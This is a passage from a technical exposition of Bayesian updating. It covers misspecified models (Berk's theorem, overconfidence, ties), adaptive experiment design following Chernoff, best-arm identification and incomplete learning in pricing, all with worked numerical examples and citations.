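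The average divergence per run may also never settle to a single rate. Suppose the learner runs the device in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and in every other block uses a device on which A and B agree. The share of informative runs then keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so when A is true the average divergence per run keeps moving between 0.064 and 0.129. The log odds in favor of A still grow by at least about 0.064 per run on average. Shalizi is therefore too pessimistic for this example in finding it hard to see how updating could succeed if the past performance of the likelihood is no guide to the future.

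The problem is more serious when the true process settles at random into one of several regimes. Suppose a factory sets each device at random, with equal probability, to give *a* either 80% or 50% of the time, and the setting never changes. The learner compares this true model with a simpler model B, in which every device gives *a* 50% of the time. If the device has the 80% setting, the log odds against B grow at the usual average rate of 0.193 per run. If it has the 50% setting, the true model gives the observed sequence only about half the probability that B does, because it put half its weight on the wrong setting. The odds then settle at 2 to 1 for B, so a learner who started at even odds ends with a 67% probability on B, which is false but gives the correct probabilities for this device. The divergence per run, averaged over both settings, tends to 0.096, which is not the growth rate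 for either one. Shalizi treats h(θ) as random, with a separate value in each regime, and applies the theorem within whichever regime has occurred.

Kakutani's dichotomy also fails here, because the whole sequence would settle the question for one setting but not the other. The dichotomy requires something like independence. *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomy in Markov Measures* (2021) proves an equivalent all-or-nothing result for a large class of Markov chains. It notes that many earlier extensions relied on a zero-one law, under which every event that depends only on the distant future has probability 0 or 1. Random regimes violate such a law.

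Even where the dichotomy survives, dependence can change which side of it a pair of models falls on. Levin, Pemantle and Peres, in *A Phase Transition in Random Coin Tossing*, study a hidden process that returns to its starting point at random times. At each return someone tosses a biased coin, and at all other times a fair one, and the learner sees only the tosses. The returns become rarer, so the evidence fades. If the tosses were independent with the same average biases, whether the learner could detect the biased coin would depend only on how fast the evidence faded, not on how biased the coin was. Harris and Keane conjectured the same for the hidden process, but Levin and colleagues disproved this. For some processes there is a critical bias, below which even an endless record cannot prove that a biased coin was used, and above which it can. This happens because returns come in clusters,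 where a strongly biased coin gives longer runs of heads than a fair coin would.

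## What the posterior does when the true model is not a candidate

Suppose the device gives *a* on two runs in three, while the learner considers only model A, with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), and model B, with (0.5, 0.5). Bayes' rule still applies even though both models are false, because it uses only the probabilities the candidates assign to the outcomes. The posterior probabilities still sum to one, so they must settle on false models or keep shifting between them.

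Few learners can be sure that the true model is among their candidates. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they try to model, uses "realizability" for the assumption that the true model has nonzero prior probability, and treats this assumption as a technical convenience.

### Berk's theorem for a finite list

Let T now stand for the true outcome distribution, which is not on the list. Each outcome x still adds ln[A(x)/B(x)] to the log odds of A over B. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by T(x) splits this into two terms:

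ln[A(x)/B(x)] = ln[T(x)/B(x)] − ln[T(x)/A(x)]

When the outcomes come from T, the average of each term on the right is a KL divergence. The drift of the log odds is therefore

D(T‖B) − D(T‖A)

If A is true, D(T‖A) is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If neither is true, the log odds move towards the model with the smaller divergence. For the device,

D(T‖A) = (2/3) ln(0.667/0.8) + (1/3) ln(0.333/0.2) = 0.0487

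D(T‖B) = (2/3) ln(0.667/0.5) + (1/3) ln(0.333/0.5) = 0.0566

so the drift is 0.0079 per outcome towards A. Liang uses the same example and prints the divergences as 0.021 and 0.025, which are these values in base-10 logarithms.

The same subtraction works for any pair on a longer list. The closest candidate is the one with the smallest D(T‖Q). Every other candidate's posterior probability eventually falls exponentially relative to that of the closest, at a rate equal to the difference between their divergences. This is the finite case of a theorem from Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. In general, the posterior concentrates on a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier, which may contain more than one point. For a finite list, this is the set of closest candidates. Economists have since built on the theorem to define Berk-Nash equilibrium,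 for learners whose own actions affect the evidence.

The theorem ranks the candidates even if none of them is good. If the learner adds model C, with probabilities (0.75, 0.25), the truth's divergence from C is only 0.0174. The log odds of C against A then rise by 0.031 per outcome on average, and C becomes more probable than A after about 150 outcomes. A learner who would have become certain of A becomes certain of C instead.

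### How long the worse candidate can lead

The drift of 0.0079 is small because the true frequency of *a* is close to 66.1%, the frequency at which A and B fit equally well. The average log odds take about 581 outcomes to go from zero to the 99% level, compared with 24 if A were true. Overcoming prior odds of 1000 to 1 against A takes about 870 outcomes, compared with 36 if A were true.

The drift is smaller, but the noise has not shrunk with it. Each step has a standard deviation of 0.65, so after 581 outcomes the log odds have a standard deviation of about 16 around an average of 4.6. The next table shows the resulting spread of beliefs for learners who start at even odds.

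| Outcomes | Average log odds, A over B | Learners over 99% sure of A | Learners over 99% sure of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 28% | 19% |
| 581 | 4.6 | 50% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 79 | 87% | 10% |
| 36,000 | 285 | 99% | 1% |

When the average learner first becomes 99% sure of the better model, more than a quarter of learners are at least 99% sure of the worse one.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, found the same pattern with a fair coin and two candidates that put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. The first is closer to the truth, and its posterior probability approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows. After 1,000 tosses, however, 14.8% of data sets still give the second, worse candidate a posterior above 99%, and the chance of this is above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

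They add that this doesn't happen when both candidates err in the same direction, for example with 0.40 and 0.42. The log odds drift towards 0.42 by 0.0074 per toss whether the rival is 0.6 or 0.40, so their average reaches the 99% level after about 617 tosses. But a single toss moves them by about 0.36 when the rival is 0.6 and by only about 0.04 when it is 0.40, because 0.40 and 0.42 give nearly the same probability to each outcome. After 617 tosses, the standard deviation of the log odds is 9.0 when the rival is 0.6 and 1.0 when it is 0.40. How often a misspecified learner is misled therefore depends on how much the candidates disagree with each other, as well as on how far each is from the truth.

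### Why the 1/k guarantee fails

When A is true, Ville's inequality gives the evidence at most a 1/99 chance of ever multiplying the odds for B over A by 99. It requires the factor for B over A, 0.625 after an *a* and 2.5 after a *b*, to average at most 1. When *a* has a true probability of 2/3, the average is

(2/3) × 0.625 + (1/3) × 2.5 = 1.25

The average likelihood ratio in favour of B therefore grows by 25% with every outcome, so the martingale argument no longer applies. The growth comes from a small share of very unlucky runs, and the logarithm of the ratio still falls by an average of 0.0079 per outcome.

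Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, address this obstacle in a general form. Their proof multiplies each rival's probabilities by the ratio of the true probabilities to the closest model's. For B the result is (0.417, 0.833), which sums to 1.25 and so is not a probability distribution. They get around this by raising the likelihood ratio to a power α between 0 and 1 before averaging.

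Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use the same device in a simpler proof. If a rival is farther from the truth than the closest model, some power α brings the average below 1, because for small α the average is roughly 1 minus α times the drift. For the device, the average of the factor raised to the power α is exactly 1 at α = 0.0368. Ville's argument then applies to the powered ratio, and the bound becomes

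probability of ever reaching k ≤ 1/k^0.0368

At k = 99 this is 84%, and the actual probability is about 83%, so roughly five learners in six will at some point be more than 99% sure of B, the worse model. When A is true, 0.63% of learners will. If one candidate is strictly closest to the truth, there is always some protection against this error, but it can be too weak to matter.

### Closeness depends on the direction of the divergence

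Which candidate is closest to the truth depends on the measure of distance. Under Bayes' rule, the relevant measure is the divergence of the truth from the candidate, because the outcomes come from the truth. A candidate can be closer by another reasonable measure without being the one the posterior favors.

Take a device with three outcomes and two candidates.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
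|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| M1 | 0.90 | 0.099999 | 0.000001 |
| M2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Change in log odds, M2 over M1 | −0.118 | +0.405 | +10.820 |

M1 has the first probability exactly right and the second nearly right. The largest error that it can make about the probability of any event, a measure called the total variation distance, is 0.01, compared with 0.10 for M2. The reverse divergence also favours it: D(M1‖T) is 0.011 and D(M2‖T) is 0.063. But

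D(T‖M1) = 0.083 and D(T‖M2) = 0.044

so the posterior goes to M2, at 0.039 per outcome.

M1 loses because of outcome 3, which occurs once in a hundred runs but has a probability of one in a million under M1. Each occurrence multiplies the odds for M2 by 50,000. Between occurrences, the evidence favours M1 by about 0.070 nats per outcome. Half of all learners see no outcome 3 in the first 68 runs, and by then they are typically 99% sure of M1. The next outcome 3 cancels the evidence from about 154 of the other outcomes.

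Whether M2 is the better model depends on what the learner wants it for. M1 gives the exact probability of outcome 1, so it is better for betting on that outcome, but someone who used it to insure against outcome 3 would lose heavily. The KL divergence severely penalises a model for assigning almost no probability to an outcome that happens, and Bayesian learning applies that penalty whatever the learner's purpose.

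### Conditions for convergence to one model

The posterior concentrates on one candidate if that candidate has positive prior probability, its divergence is finite and strictly smaller than every other candidate's, and the average log-likelihood ratios in a single long run converge to fixed values.

A candidate that gives probability zero to an outcome that can occur has infinite divergence. When that outcome occurs, it eliminates the candidate, and learning continues with any that remain. If every candidate rules out an outcome that can occur, all of them are eventually eliminated. Suppose the truth is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), one candidate is (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the other is (0.5, 0, 0.5). In three runs out of four, outcome 2 comes before outcome 3 and eliminates the second candidate, so the learner becomes certain of the first. About ten outcomes later, on average, outcome 3 eliminates the first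 candidate too. Every likelihood is then zero, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Kleijn and van der Vaart define 0/0 as 0, which gives every candidate a posterior probability of zero. Their theorems exclude this case by assuming that the smallest divergence is finite.

When outcomes are dependent, divergence rates replace divergences, as in Shalizi's theorem. For example, a process might switch between *a* and *b* with probability 0.7, while the learner considers only models A and B, under which the runs are independent. The divergence rate is 0.305 from A and 0.082 from B, so the learner settles on B.

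The averages need not settle if the process keeps changing. Suppose the device uses A's probabilities for 1 run, B's for 2 runs, A's for 4, B's for 8, and so on. After 511 runs the average log odds are 28 in favour of A. After 1,023 runs they are 86 in favour of B, and the swings keep growing. The learner becomes nearly certain of A, then of B, then of A again, and so on forever. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi remarks that when all the hypotheses are wrong, conditions on the prior alone do not seem to be enough to guarantee convergence. This example shows why with only two candidates, since no choice of prior odds between A and B would stop the swings.

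A finite list always has at least one closest candidate, but an infinite list may have none, or a set of them of unknown size, as De Blasi and Walker (2012) point out in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*. They prove that, under a condition on the prior, the posterior concentrates around the whole set. The set contains a single model if the list is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. A finite list of different models is never convex. For example, mixing A and B in the proportions 5 to 4 reproduces the true (2/3, 1/3) exactly, but the mixture is not on the list. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions for convergence to a single point and finds that exponential models, which include the normal and binomial families, meet them under mild assumptions.

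Infinite lists can also fail more seriously. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted ordinary regression models that assume constant noise variance to data whose noise variance was not constant. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse models with more and more variables. This cannot happen in the limit with a finite list, because there are only finitely many bad models and the posterior odds of each against the closest model shrink at a fixed exponential rate.

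Bayesian learning can find the right value of a parameter even when every candidate model is false. Suppose two candidates hold that readings are normal with standard deviation 1, and that their mean is 0 or 1. Each reading x adds ½ − x to the log odds of mean 0 against mean 1. If the true mean is 0, this term averages ½ even if the errors are not normal, so the learner still finds the right mean. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a much more general version, in which a Bayesian regression that wrongly assumes normal errors still finds the right curve.

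Learners may be overconfident before the posterior converges, though. If they assume a standard deviation of 1 but the true value is 3, about 14% of them are more than 99% sure of the wrong mean after 20 readings. If the true value were 1, about one in 1,800 would be.

### Candidates at equal distance

Two candidates with the same outcome distribution, like the two manufacturers, always keep their prior odds, whether or not they are true. If the candidates have different distributions that are equally far from the truth, their odds can change.

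Suppose a coin is fair, but the two candidates put the probability of heads at 1/4 and 3/4. The divergence is 0.144 for each. As with recoveries and failures in the drug example, the log odds are ln 3 times the surplus of heads over tails, and their drift is zero. Over many tosses the surplus stays small relative to the number of tosses, but its typical size grows like the square root of that number. A surplus of five either way makes the learner more than 99% sure of one candidate.

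After 10,000 tosses the surplus is even, and the learner is less than 99% sure of either model only if the surplus is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, which has a probability of about 4%. So with probability about 96% the learner is more than 99% sure of one of the two false models, and it is equally likely to be either one.

Yang and Zhu call this behaviour "ugly" and calculate it for candidates at 0.4 and 0.6. The table compares the two pairs.

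| Tosses of a fair coin | Over 99% sure of one model, candidates 1/4 and 3/4 | Over 99% sure of one model, candidates 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.4% | 72.8% |
| 10,000 | 96.0% | 91.2% |
| 100,000 | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.6% | 99.1% |

More data make the learner more certain, although they contain no information that favours either candidate.

The certainty doesn't last, because a random walk without drift returns to zero infinitely often. The learner eventually goes back to even odds and then becomes nearly certain again, perhaps of the other model. Berk's 1966 paper contains an example in which the posterior never converges to anything. The swings also become slower. The average time until the next return to zero is infinite, and in about 41% of long runs one of the two candidates is ahead more than 90% of the time. Someone who watched such a run would probably conclude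 that the learner had settled on one model. *Embedded Agency* lists endless oscillation, poorly calibrated probabilities and unreliable estimates of hidden variables among the problems of a learner whose prior excludes the truth.

Exact ties are rare, but near ties behave like exact ones for a long time. The noise is larger than the accumulated drift for about the first (σ/drift)² outcomes, which is about 6,800 for the device with a true frequency of 2/3.

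Yang and Zhu suspect that near ties explain a long-standing puzzle in evolutionary biology. Biologists use Bayesian methods to infer family trees of species from genetic sequences, and the posterior probabilities are so often 100% that it has become common to report only the lower ones. Yet different assumptions about how sequences evolve can give different trees from the same data, each with a posterior probability near 100%. Since all such models simplify evolution, the competing trees may be almost equally wrong. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports the same pattern in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures of fit showed only small differences.

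### How a continuum of parameters breaks some ties

With finitely many candidates, models that have the same outcome distribution keep their prior odds. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that when the candidates form a continuum, Bayes' rule selects among explanations that fit the data equally well, even without an added preference for simplicity.

Jin's example is a worker with an unsuccessful career, who considers two numbers between 0 and 1: ability q and circumstances c. Two measures of the worker's results have averages q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a fixed number between 0 and 1, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Both true averages are zero. The divergence of the truth from a pair (q, c) is

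½ q² [(c − d)² + (q − c)²]

This is zero if q = 0, whatever c is, and also if q and c both equal d. The worker can attribute the poor results to a complete lack of ability, or to real ability that the circumstances exactly cancel. Both explanations predict the same data, so if the worker's list contained just one pair of each kind, the odds between the two pairs would never change.

With a smooth prior over all pairs, the probability of an explanation includes that of nearby pairs. After t observations, only pairs whose divergence is at most about 1/t keep a substantial share of the posterior. These pairs form a strip around the line q = 0, whose width shrinks like 1/√t, and a disc around the point (d, d), whose radius shrinks like 1/√t and whose area therefore shrinks like 1/t. So the odds for "no ability" over "cancelled ability" grow like √t, and the prior affects only the constant factor.

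Jin uses the term "local learning coefficient" for the exponent at which this probability shrinks. The coefficient is ½ for the line and 1 for the point. Among the closest parameters, the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest coefficient. An explanation has a small coefficient if few quantities have to take exact values, or if the fit worsens only slowly as those quantities move away from them. If the divergence around an isolated point grew with the fourth power of the distance instead of the square, the radius would shrink like t to the power −¼, and the point would keep more of its probability.

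This selection is much slower than ordinary learning. In the worker's case, multiplying the odds by 99 takes about 9,800 times as many observations, whereas for A against B it takes only 24 more outcomes when A is true. The selection also doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the posterior still moves to "no ability" if the worker really is able and the circumstances cancel the ability exactly.

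The learning coefficient also doesn't break ties between *different* distributions. Jin shows in a supplement that the learning coefficients contribute amounts of order ln t to the log odds, while the random walk between two equally close distributions has a size of order √t. The random walk therefore dominates, and the posterior keeps swinging between the two. With three or more tied distributions, each becomes nearly certain infinitely often. A distribution could fail to do so only if its log probability for every outcome were a weighted average of its rivals' log probabilities, with the same weights for every outcome. No distribution meets this condition, because averaging the logarithms of different distributions gives probabilities that sum to less than one.

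Yang and Zhu describe an intermediate case. The data are errors from a fair balance, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one model the balance has a negative bias of unknown size, and in the other the bias is positive. Both models fit best as the bias approaches zero, where they coincide. Over many large data sets, the posterior probability of the negative model is spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of converging to ½, 0 or 1. About 2% of the data sets therefore make one model more than 99% probable. If both models wrongly set the standard deviation to 1/3, that share rises to about 44%.

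### Why the posterior gives no warning

A posterior of 99.99% does not show whether a candidate is true or only the closest to the truth. Suppose 67 of the first 100 runs give *a*, close to the true frequency of 2/3. The learner who started at even odds now gives A 78% and B 22%, which looks like ordinary uncertainty between two reasonable models. But both models fit the data badly when each is checked separately.

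| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 78% | 22% |
| 100 × divergence of the observed frequencies from the model | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Probability of a count at least this far out in the observed direction | 1 in 650 | 1 in 2,300 |

If a two-outcome model is true, the quantity in the second row averages about ½, however many outcomes are observed. Here it is about ten times that for both models. The log odds of A over B are the difference, 5.9 − 4.6, or about 1.3, so any misfit the two models share cancels out.

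The denominator of Bayes' rule is the probability that the learner gave to the data in advance, which *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) calls the prior predictive distribution. It becomes very small when every candidate fits badly. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one again, so they no longer show how badly the candidates fit.

The drug example can illustrate an extreme case given by Liang. If 100 patients in a row recover, the odds that the drug is good, with a recovery rate of 3/4, grow by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰. Yet the probability of such a run with a good drug is only about 1 in 3 trillion. The learner also becomes ever more confident that one in four future patients will fail to recover, although none has failed so far.

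The learner can become certain of a model faster when that model fits worse. If the device gives *a* 95% of the time, the truth's divergence from A is 0.094, nearly twice as large as when the frequency is 2/3. But B fits much worse than A, with a divergence of 0.495, so the log odds move towards A at 0.401 per outcome, fifty times as fast as at 2/3 and twice as fast as when A is true. The learner reaches 99% confidence in A after about 12 outcomes on average. Confidence that grows much faster than it would if the model were true can therefore be a sign that the model is wrong.

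Within Bayes' rule, the only sign that the true model is missing is an outcome that every remaining candidate gives probability zero, which leaves the posterior undefined. If every candidate gives every outcome positive probability, this never happens.

The posterior doesn't show that every candidate is wrong, but the learner can look for this by checking the fit of each one separately, as in the last two rows of the table. Sosa and colleagues list model checking among the uses of predictive distributions. The learner works out what data a model would produce and compares them with the actual data. For the device, 100 runs are enough to cast serious doubt on both candidates, long before the posterior has settled on either. The check doesn't supply a better model, so the learner still has to add candidates or change how they use the posterior.

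A model check can detect only the kind of misfit it tests for. If a learner with candidates A and B observes the switching process, the log odds for B grow by an average of 0.223 per outcome, exactly as they would if B were true, and a check on the proportion of *a*'s shows no misfit. A check on the number of switches does, because 100 outcomes would contain about 50 switches under B, with a standard deviation of 5, and the process produces about 69.

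## When the learner's own choices determine the evidence

When a scientist chooses an experiment or a shopkeeper sets a price, that choice affects what they can learn from the outcome. The divergence between two candidates then also depends on the action. A learner who chooses actions for what they reveal can identify the true model much faster than one who follows a fixed routine. But choosing them for another reason, such as profit, may cause the learner to stop learning before finding the truth.

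### Choosing an experiment for the favoured model

Suppose the learner can test a machine with either the alarm monitor or its mirror image, a test that sometimes certifies a sound machine. If the machine is faulty, the monitor gives 0.148 nats per check and the certificate test gives 0.046. If the machine is sound, the figures are swapped. A learner who alternates between the tests gains an average of 0.097 nats per check whichever model is true. To gain 0.148 nats on every check, the learner would have to know already which model is true.

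The statistician Herman Chernoff found a way around this in 1959. The learner acts as if the currently favoured model were true and chooses the experiment that would confirm it fastest. *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, reprinted 1992) opens with a scientist who similarly starts with tentative experiments and uses the impression they give to design more informative ones.

With several rivals, the one with the smallest divergence sets the speed, so the learner should make that smallest divergence as large as possible. Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, write the rule as a formula. If P is the favoured model, the best rate is

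r(P) = max over q of min over rivals Q of Σ q(e) Dₑ(P‖Q)

where Dₑ is the divergence when the learner runs experiment e, and q(e) is the share of observations that the learner gives to e. At each step, the learner picks an experiment at random with the probabilities q that reach this maximum.

Suppose there are three models and two experiments. Experiment X separates model 1 from model 2 at 0.2 nats per observation, but models 1 and 3 assign the same probabilities to its outcomes. Experiment Y separates model 1 from model 3 at 0.1 nats per observation, but models 1 and 2 assign the same probabilities to its outcomes. If model 1 is true, the rates are as follows.

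| Share of observations on X | Rate against model 2 | Rate against model 3 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 1/2 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |

A learner who runs only one of the experiments never gathers evidence against one of the two rivals. The best mixture runs Y, the weaker experiment, twice as often as the other, because the learner has to rule out both rivals. Starting from equal priors, the posterior probability of model 1 implied by the average log odds reaches 99% after about 79 observations with this mixture and about 92 with an equal split.

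The best mixture depends on which model is favoured. If model 2 is favoured, the learner should use only X, because models 1 and 3 make the same prediction for X, so one observation counts against both.

### What Chernoff proved

To choose the true model with a small error probability δ, the learner needs a log-likelihood ratio of about ln(1/δ) against every rival. No choice of experiments can raise the slowest-growing of these ratios by more than r(P) per observation on average, so the learner needs at least about ln(1/δ)/r(P) observations. Chernoff's rule attains this bound in the limit of small δ, even though the learner does not know P at the start. The probability that a wrong model still leads after n observations falls exponentially with n, so the average number of observations chosen while a wrong model leads is bounded and becomes a negligible share of the total as δ shrinks.

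In Chernoff's version of the result, each observation costs c, and the expected total cost approaches −c ln c / r(P) as c goes to zero. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973) adds that a procedure that does better than this for one model must do worse by an order of magnitude for another.

The original proof covered finitely many models, finitely many experiments and two decisions. Bessler extended it to any finite number of decisions and infinitely many experiments, and Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended it to infinitely many models. According to Chernoff, the optimality breaks down in Albert's setting when the hypotheses touch, as they do when testing whether one drug works better than another. The difference between the drugs can be arbitrarily small, and r(P) goes to zero as it shrinks. With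 finitely many models, the best rate is positive if every pair of models can be distinguished by some experiment.

Chernoff's proof also requires every experiment to separate every pair of hypotheses, a condition that X and Y do not meet. Nitinawarat and colleagues removed this condition by modifying the rule slightly so that the learner occasionally picks an experiment uniformly at random. Engineers call this field controlled sensing. *Sequential Controlled Sensing for Composite Multihypothesis Testing* (2019) extends it to hypotheses that leave some quantities unspecified.

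If there are only two models and the number of observations is fixed in advance, the learner can make the error probability fall at the fastest exponential rate by repeating the experiment with the largest Chernoff information, without adapting to past results. With three models, adapting can help. In an example from Nitinawarat and colleagues, an event has happened at one of three locations, each with its own sensor, and the learner reads one sensor at a time. The sensor at the event gives a 1 with probability 0.2, and the others do so with probability 0.8. With a schedule set in advance, the error probability falls at an exponential rate of at most 0.149 per reading. If the learner always reads the sensor at the currently most probable location, the rate is at least 0.197. Cutting the error probability by a factor of 1000 therefore takes about 46 more readings with the schedule and at most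 35 with the adaptive rule. A learner who can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs about 8 more on average.

### The weak start

Chernoff's guarantee is asymptotic, and the rule can perform badly with finite samples. In the survey, Chernoff conceded that the rule treats an estimate based on a few observations "with as much respect" as one based on many.

Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, used simulation to measure the loss this causes. One coin in a set lands heads 45% of the time and the others 50%, and the experimenter has to find the odd one. Chernoff's rule is to keep flipping the coin that currently seems odd, which gives 0.0050 nats of evidence per flip on average if the guess is right. The experimenter stops when the likelihood of the leading hypothesis is 99 times that of its strongest rival. By the time formula,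 this takes about 918 flips for any number of coins.

| Coins | Average flips, Chernoff's rule | Average flips, all coins flipped equally |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,518 | 2,695 |
| 6 | 2,713 | 8,896 |
| 12 | 6,060 | 24,206 |

The advantage of designing the experiments grows with the number of coins. But with twelve coins, the experimenter needs more than six times as many flips as the formula predicts, because she uses most of them to find out which coin to concentrate on.

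Chernoff's rule can even be slower than a method with a worse long-run rate. Suppose two of three machines are faulty and the learner wants to find the sound one. Each check of the machine that seems sound gives an average of 0.046 nats of evidence against each rival hypothesis. Each check of another machine gives an average of 0.148 nats against the hypothesis that it is the sound one, and none against the hypothesis that the third machine is. Dividing the checks equally between those two machines therefore gives 0.074 nats per check against each rival, so Chernoff's rule checks only them. The statisticians Box and Hill proposed a criterion that weights the divergence between each pair of models by the two posterior probabilities. In this problem it always selects the machine that seems sound, so its long-run rate is 37% lower.

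Meeter and colleagues simulated a three-coin problem of this kind. They expected Box and Hill's method to be about 80% as efficient as Chernoff's in the long run, but Chernoff's rule took 201 flips on average and Box and Hill's took 140. They then modified Chernoff's rule so that the experimenter flips the coin belonging to the strongest current rival, instead of choosing at random among all the rivals. The modified rule has the same long-run rate as the original but took only 115 flips. Much of the original rule's extra flipping therefore came from ignoring which rivals the evidence had already weakened.

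### Finding the best option

Machine learning researchers have given much attention to a related problem called *best-arm identification*. An experimenter has several options, such as drugs or website designs, and wants to know which is best on average, but not necessarily how good each one is. The options are called *arms*, after the levers of slot machines. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, acknowledges a large debt to Chernoff and points out that the problem is a choice among several hypotheses with sequentially chosen experiments.

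Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, found the minimum average number of observations for any method whose error probability is at most δ. It is approximately ln(1/δ) divided by

max over w of min over λ of Σ w(a) d(μ(a), λ(a))

where w(a) is the share of observations on arm a, μ(a) is its true average, and d is the divergence between outcome distributions with the two averages. The minimum runs over every set of averages λ for which a different arm is best. This is Chernoff's formula again, with a continuum of rivals.

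The problem is harder when the recovery rates can take a continuum of values. Suppose that patients recover with probability 3/4 on one drug and 1/4 on another, and that the experimenter wants at most a 1% chance of choosing the worse drug. If the experimenter knows these two rates but not which drug has which, each patient provides 0.549 nats of evidence on average, and the bound is about 8 patients. If the rates are unknown, the experimenter must also rule out the possibility that both are close to 1/2 and the drug that looks worse is slightly better. Each patient then provides at most 0.131 nats on average, and the bound is about 34 patients.

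Garivier and Kaufmann also give a method, Track-and-Stop, that matches the bound in the limit. After each observation, the experimenter estimates the averages, calculates the best shares for those estimates, and moves the actual shares towards them. An unlucky start can make a good arm look so bad that the experimenter abandons it and never collects the observations that would correct the mistake, so the method requires some observations of every arm. The largest share doesn't always go to the best arm. For three arms with success rates of 50%, 10% and 2%, it goes to the second-best, which gets 42% of the observations.

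Russo's method is simpler. The learner finds the two options with the highest posterior probabilities of being best and picks one at random. The posterior probability that a wrong option is best then falls exponentially, at the best possible rate if the learner chooses between the two with the right probabilities. Equal probabilities give at least half that rate on every problem. Russo contrasts this with Thompson sampling, a popular method for earning as much as possible during the experiment. Thompson sampling gives almost all observations to the option that seems best, so it needs a huge number to show that no other option is better.

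Some versions of the problem took longer to settle. In 2023, *Open Problem* described as unsolved the version in which the experimenter fixes the number of observations in advance and wants to minimize the probability of error. *Optimal Multi-Objective Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2025) treats options that differ on several objectives at once.

### When acting for reward stops the learning

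Good's result that gathering more evidence never lowers expected utility assumes that the evidence is free. A seller who tries a price to learn about demand may give up profit, because another price might have earned more.

Suppose a seller considers two demand models. Under "flat" demand, a customer buys with probability 80% minus 3 percentage points per dollar of the price. Under "steep" demand, the probability is 120% minus 7 points per dollar, at prices where this is between 0% and 100%.

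| Price | Chance of a sale, flat | Chance of a sale, steep | Average revenue, flat | Average revenue, steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.57 | 54% | 60% | $4.65 | $5.14 |
| $10.00 | 50% | 50% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $13.33 | 40% | 27% | $5.33 | $3.56 |

The best price is $13.33 if demand is flat and $8.57 if it is steep. A seller who gives each model a probability of 50% and maximizes expected revenue from the next customer charges $10. Both models predict a 50% chance of a sale at that price, so the divergence between their predictions is zero. The posterior therefore stays at 50%, and the seller charges every later customer $10.

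The seller can also end up at 50% after starting elsewhere. Suppose that demand is flat and the seller initially gives "flat" a probability below 50%. The price is then below $10, and the evidence gradually raises this probability. As it approaches 50%, the price approaches $10, and each customer provides less evidence than the one before. No single customer moves the log odds far enough to pass zero. The posterior probability of the true model therefore converges to 50% from any such prior and never exceeds it.

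A seller who initially favours the true model may still fail to identify it. If demand is flat, the odds of "steep" over "flat" are a martingale whatever prices the seller sets, by the argument behind Ville's inequality. If the odds start below 1, they stay below 1 and can settle only at 0, where the seller knows the truth, or at 1, where learning stops. Because the odds are a bounded martingale, their expected limit equals their starting value, so the probability of settling at 1 equals the starting odds. A seller who begins with 80% on the true model has starting odds of 1 to 4 against it, and so fails to identify it with probability 25%.

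Economists call this *incomplete learning*. McLennan's *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (1984) studies a monopolist that cannot tell from its sales which demand curve is right, because the curves agree at the price it charges. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) analyses what happens if a seller who knows that one of two demand models is right always sets prices to maximize immediate revenue.

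A seller at 50% who charges $13 instead of $10 loses an average of 45 cents per customer and gains about 0.03 nats of evidence from each. Reaching 99% takes about 145 customers and costs about $65. Knowing the right model is then worth an average of 24 cents per customer, so the seller recovers the $65 after about 270 more customers. A seller who expects many customers should experiment, but one who cares little about distant revenue should not. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, prove that under general conditions the beliefs of a learner who discounts future rewards converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal only in some cases, so incomplete learning isn't always a mistake.

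Choosing actions for their reward does not prevent learning if every action separates the candidates. Chernoff describes a problem proposed by the statistician Herbert Robbins, in which one of two options has a known higher success rate but the experimenter does not know which. The best policy is always to use the option more likely to be the better one. With the two drugs above, each patient provides 0.549 nats whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the doctor loses no information by prescribing the more promising one.

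### Berk-Nash equilibrium

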